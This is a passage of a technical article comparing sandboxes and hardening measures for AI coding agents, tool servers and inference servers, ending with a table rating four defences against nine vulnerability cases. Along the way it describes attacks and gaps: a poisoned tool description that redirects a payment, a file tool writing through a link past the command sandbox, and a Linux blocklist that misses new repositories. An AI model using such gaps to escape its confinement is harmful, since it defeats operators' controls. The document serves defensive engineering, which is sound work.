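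Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that the command sandbox does not cover Claude Code's file tools or tool servers. In the GhostApproval attack, the file-editing tool wrote through the link, so turning on the command sandbox would not have confined that write. Anthropic also offers a separate program, still in beta preview, that runs all of Claude Code in the same kind of sandbox.

That program blocks changes to a repository's settings and hooks. On macOS, the block covers repositories created during the session, so it would have obstructed part of Cyata's attack on the Git server, which used such a repository. On Linux, the program builds its list of blocked files only once, at launch, so it would have missed that repository. On either system, any command in the settings would still run inside the sandbox.

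A container gives a process its own view of files, other processes and the network. It offers more ways to limit a program than the command sandbox, but it still uses the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* states that Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, which leaves most system calls available. Operators can block more, remove network access, make files read-only and run the program as an ordinary user.

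### Sandboxes that put something in between

gVisor is a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself, so that few reach the host's kernel. An attacker must usually break gVisor before trying to exploit a kernel bug. The cost depends on the work. In Anthropic's figures, pure calculation is about as fast as before, simple system calls take about twice as long, and heavy opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower. A video decoder mostly calculates, so it suits gVisor well. Installing a project's dependencies can involve opening thousands of small files. If those operations normally took one second in total, they could take between 10 seconds and more than three minutes.

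A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine, to reach the host. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic rates both virtual machines and gVisor as excellent when set up correctly, and cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically the safer of the two.

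WebAssembly is hard to place in this order. A developer compiles a program, such as an image decoder, into instructions for a runtime, which gives the program a block of memory and a list of functions it may call. A memory error can damage the decoder's own data but can't reach outside its block, and the decoder can't make system calls to attack the kernel directly. The runtime can also give it access to particular directories. Wasmtime has built its directory access on cap-std (*wasi_common/tokio/dir.rs*). Neil warns that not every runtime fully enforces such limits. Software that depends on a graphics processor or native libraries may be difficult to compile to WebAssembly.

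| Sandbox | Effect of a bug in the host's kernel | Use in agent products |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock, Seatbelt, seccomp | May allow escape | OpenShell uses Landlock; Claude Code's command sandbox is optional |
| Container | May allow escape | OpenClaw's sandbox, off by default |
| gVisor | Attacker must usually break gVisor first | An option in Anthropic's guide |
| Small virtual machine | Attacker must usually break the hypervisor first | Standard for Claude Code's cloud sessions and Docker Sandboxes |
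| WebAssembly | Attacker must break the runtime first | Not among the options in Anthropic's guides |

A stronger barrier around the kernel doesn't control what a program sends over a permitted network connection. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes three copies of the same coding agent: one in a small virtual machine, one in OpenShell with strict network rules, and one in both. The virtual machine isolates kernel exploits but doesn't filter traffic, while OpenShell blocks unauthorised transfers but shares the host's kernel. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product, but its argument for combining the two sandboxes follows from how they work.

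### AgentBound

AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues built, divides the decision about what each sandbox should allow between a tool server's developer and its user. The developer supplies a manifest, a short file that lists general capabilities such as reading files or making network connections. The user then approves specific directories and web addresses. If Ana's file server declares that it reads files, she might allow it to read `project`. A request for a capability missing from the manifest stops the run.

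AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container with access only to what Ana approved. It mounts the approved directories, passes in the approved environment variables, and blocks connections to all but the approved addresses. The server's code needs no changes. But AgentBound installs the server's package before it blocks these connections, so a malicious installer might still be able to connect to unapproved addresses.

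Few existing servers have a manifest, so the researchers had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers. They reported an accuracy of 80.9% based on developers' responses, but this counts only the 21 projects that reached a decision, 17 of which accepted the manifest and four of which rejected it. The researchers had sent manifests to 96 projects. Four were still discussing theirs, and 74% did not respond. Developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

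In a second test, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The models' manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%) about whether a server needed a capability. Most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities, so matches on unneeded capabilities raise this figure. A better measure is the number of manifests that matched completely, which was 28 of 48. Most of the differences were capabilities the models had left out, which would break a server but not expose anything.

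AgentBound stopped nine attacks, including attempts to steal an SSH key and to contact an unapproved address. The attacks came from malicious servers, but the same limits would apply to an honest server with a path traversal vulnerability. AgentBound doesn't stop attacks that stay within the approved limits. In one test, a poisoned tool description contained an instruction to redirect a cryptocurrency payment, and the payment tool sent the payment through a permitted connection.

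AgentBound added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to the time it took to start a server. After that, each file, network or settings operation took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. An agent usually starts a server once and then waits much longer for the model, so Ana would hardly notice the delay. The protection still depends on Docker and the host's kernel.

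### Protecting native code

Rewriting a large decoder in a memory-safe language can take years. In the meantime, developers can make its memory errors harder to exploit.

A hardened allocator checks for double frees, keeps its own records away from the program's data, and delays the reuse of released blocks. In the document parser described at the beginning, the delay would make the attacker's caption less likely to fill the block that the old pointer still referred to. An attacker may be able to shorten the delay by requesting enough memory. Placing unused pages after some blocks can also stop an overflow, but it uses extra memory.

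Such an allocator protects only the memory it manages. Go has its own allocator, so replacing the standard C allocator would not have protected the tensor data that Ollama kept on Go's heap. Runtimes for other languages, such as Python and JavaScript, also manage much of their own memory.

Memory tagging uses the processor to detect bad accesses. On Arm processors that support it, each 16-byte piece of memory has a 4-bit tag, and each pointer carries a tag that must match. When the allocator releases a block, it changes the block's tag, so an old pointer normally no longer matches. If the new tag is picked at random from the 16 possible values, an old pointer still has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so an attacker who can make a server restart after each crash may eventually succeed.

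An allocator can guarantee that neighbouring blocks have different memory tags. That would catch an overflow like the one in vLLM's video decoder, which runs straight into the next block. The sparse tensor flaw let an attacker choose a more distant position, where the tag could still match. The tags add 4 bits to every 128 bits of memory, or about 3.1%. The effect on speed varies with the program and processor. Many servers lack the hardware for tagging, and these tags don't cover a graphics processor's separate memory.

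Control-flow integrity is a compiler feature that checks that a stored address belongs to a suitable function before the program calls it. An attacker who overwrites the address can't simply direct the program to arbitrary code. The check doesn't stop the overflow or protect other data, and it has no effect on a leak like Ollama's. Developers must compile it into the program, so a vLLM operator who installs OpenCV as a ready-made package gets whatever protections its copy of FFmpeg was built with.

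### Decoding in a separate process

A stronger measure for a file parser is to give it nothing worth stealing. For a video, this could work as follows:

1. The inference server downloads the file and passes its bytes to a small decoding process.
2. That process has no keys, no network access and no access to the user's files. A seccomp filter allows it only the few system calls it needs.
3. The process decodes the video and returns the pictures in a simple format with a known size.
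4. The server checks that the number of bytes matches the stated width and height, and then gives the pictures to the model.
5. The process exits, so the next user's video goes to a new one.

An attacker who exploits the decoder can still return false pictures or crash the process, but would also have to escape the sandbox to read prompts or contact another server. The check in step 4 is essential because a false length could otherwise cause the same kind of error as in Ollama.

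Moving the pictures between the two processes adds the most overhead. A frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three bytes per pixel takes up about 6.2 MB, so 32 frames need about 199 MB. The processes can avoid copying this data by sharing a block of memory that holds nothing else. Starting a new process for every file also adds a delay, but an operator can keep several processes ready.

The same design would have limited the Ollama leak, because a separate process for converting the model would have had the attacker's file in its memory but not other users' conversations or keys.

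### Secrets already inside the process

A sandbox limits what a process can reach, but it doesn't separate the data within that process. Suppose Ana's team runs a vulnerable version of Ollama in a virtual machine that can access only model files. The attack still copies prompts and environment variables into a new model, because they are in the same process as the faulty converter. A network rule could block the upload to the attacker's registry, but the virtual machine alone would not.

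Many tool servers also hold secrets. In the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated, 79.6% of the 296 servers needed to read environment variables, which often contain keys.

Anthropic recommends keeping keys in a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's requests and adds the right key before passing them on. The agent can then use a service without having the key. Claude Code's cloud sessions handle the user's GitHub token this way and put only a more limited credential inside the virtual machine.

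An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy while the attack lasts. Anthropic also warns that an agent can send data to any permitted address. Using a proxy protects keys but not prompts, because an inference server must hold prompts in memory to answer them. Running separate servers for different teams would at least reduce how many conversations one flaw can expose.

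### Does strict confinement stop useful work?

A coding agent may need to download packages, run a database, start containers and push changes to GitHub. A sandbox that blocks all of these makes the agent much less useful, and developers may turn the sandbox off. In Claude Code, if a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask the user for permission to run it outside, which brings back approval prompts and their weaknesses.

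Anthropic argues that confinement can make agents more useful. According to its sandbox announcement, Claude can run commands inside the sandbox without asking each time. Anthropic found 84% fewer permission prompts in internal testing. This is the vendor's own figure and doesn't show how many tasks failed, but fewer interruptions do give developers a reason to keep the sandbox on.

The objection is strongest for the process that runs arbitrary builds and tests, and much weaker for the components in which most of these flaws occurred. An email converter needs only the message and a temporary directory, and a video decoder needs neither the network nor the user's home directory. Developers can confine these programs tightly without restricting the agent's main work. A build can have wider access in a virtual machine that contains the project but not the developer's personal keys.

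AgentBound avoids some of the problem by allowing different access for each server. But it requires the user's consent each time for directories that change from task to task, so it could also produce many prompts. Some developers who reviewed its manifests suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, which would let a user start with less access and add more when needed.

### The nine cases

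*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compares 12 defences for MCP and finds that none covers more than 34% of the threats on its list. The paper's own combined design covers 91%, but only in theory. The list is mostly about malicious tools and instructions and has no separate entry for path traversal or memory errors, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences in this section.

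In the table below, "prevented" means the defence stops the attacker from exploiting the flaw, and "contained" means the attacker can still exploit it but gains less. The ratings are for defences applied correctly to the vulnerable program. The sandbox surrounds the whole program and holds only the files the program needs, except in OpenClaw's case, where the flaw concerns what the sandbox holds.

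| Case | Kernel-enforced paths | Sandbox | Hardened native code | Separate decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filesystem server | Prevented: requests can't leave the allowed directory | Contained: other directories are absent | No effect: no memory error | No effect: no decoder involved |
| Anthropic's Git server | Prevented for outside repositories and staged files; no effect on argument injection, where Git opens the file itself | Contained: Git can reach only the attached repository | No effect: no memory error | No effect: no decoder involved |
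| Coding assistants | Prevented if the harness, not the model, sets the directory | Contained: login and startup files are absent | No effect: no memory error | No effect: the editing tool writes the file |
| Unstructured and Semantic Kernel | Prevented: files stay in the chosen directory | Contained: files land inside the sandbox | No effect: no memory error | Contained for Unstructured's converter; no effect on Semantic Kernel, which only transfers a file |
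| OpenClaw's broad mounts | No effect: the keys are beneath the mounted directory | No effect: the keys are already inside | No effect: no memory error | No effect: no decoder involved |
| Ollama | No effect: no path leaves its directory | Contained if network rules block the upload; otherwise no effect on data in memory | No effect from a C allocator or control-flow integrity: the flaw reads Go's heap | Contained: no prompts or keys nearby |
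| vLLM's video decoding | No effect: the flaw is in memory | Contained: the host stays out of reach, but vLLM's prompts don't | Contained: usually a crash instead of a takeover | Contained: the decoder has no keys or network |
| llama.cpp and Bun | No effect: the flaws are in memory | Contained: the attacker's code stays inside | Contained: using an old address usually causes a crash | No effect: the flaws are mostly outside file decoding |
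| MONAI Label | Prevented: uploads stay in the storage folder | Contained: the planted file runs inside the sandbox | No effect: no memory error | No effect: the upload function writes the file |

OpenClaw's broad mount is the only flaw in the table that none of the four defences addresses, because the operator's configuration gives the agent access to the keys. A narrower mount or an allowlist would remove that access. Kernel-enforced resolution would, however, prevent the races in OpenClaw's OpenShell backend.

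An attack can do serious damage even when a sandbox contains it. A container could have kept MONAI Label's attackers away from the rest of the university's server, but they could still have reached the medical scans, because the program needs access to the scans to label them.
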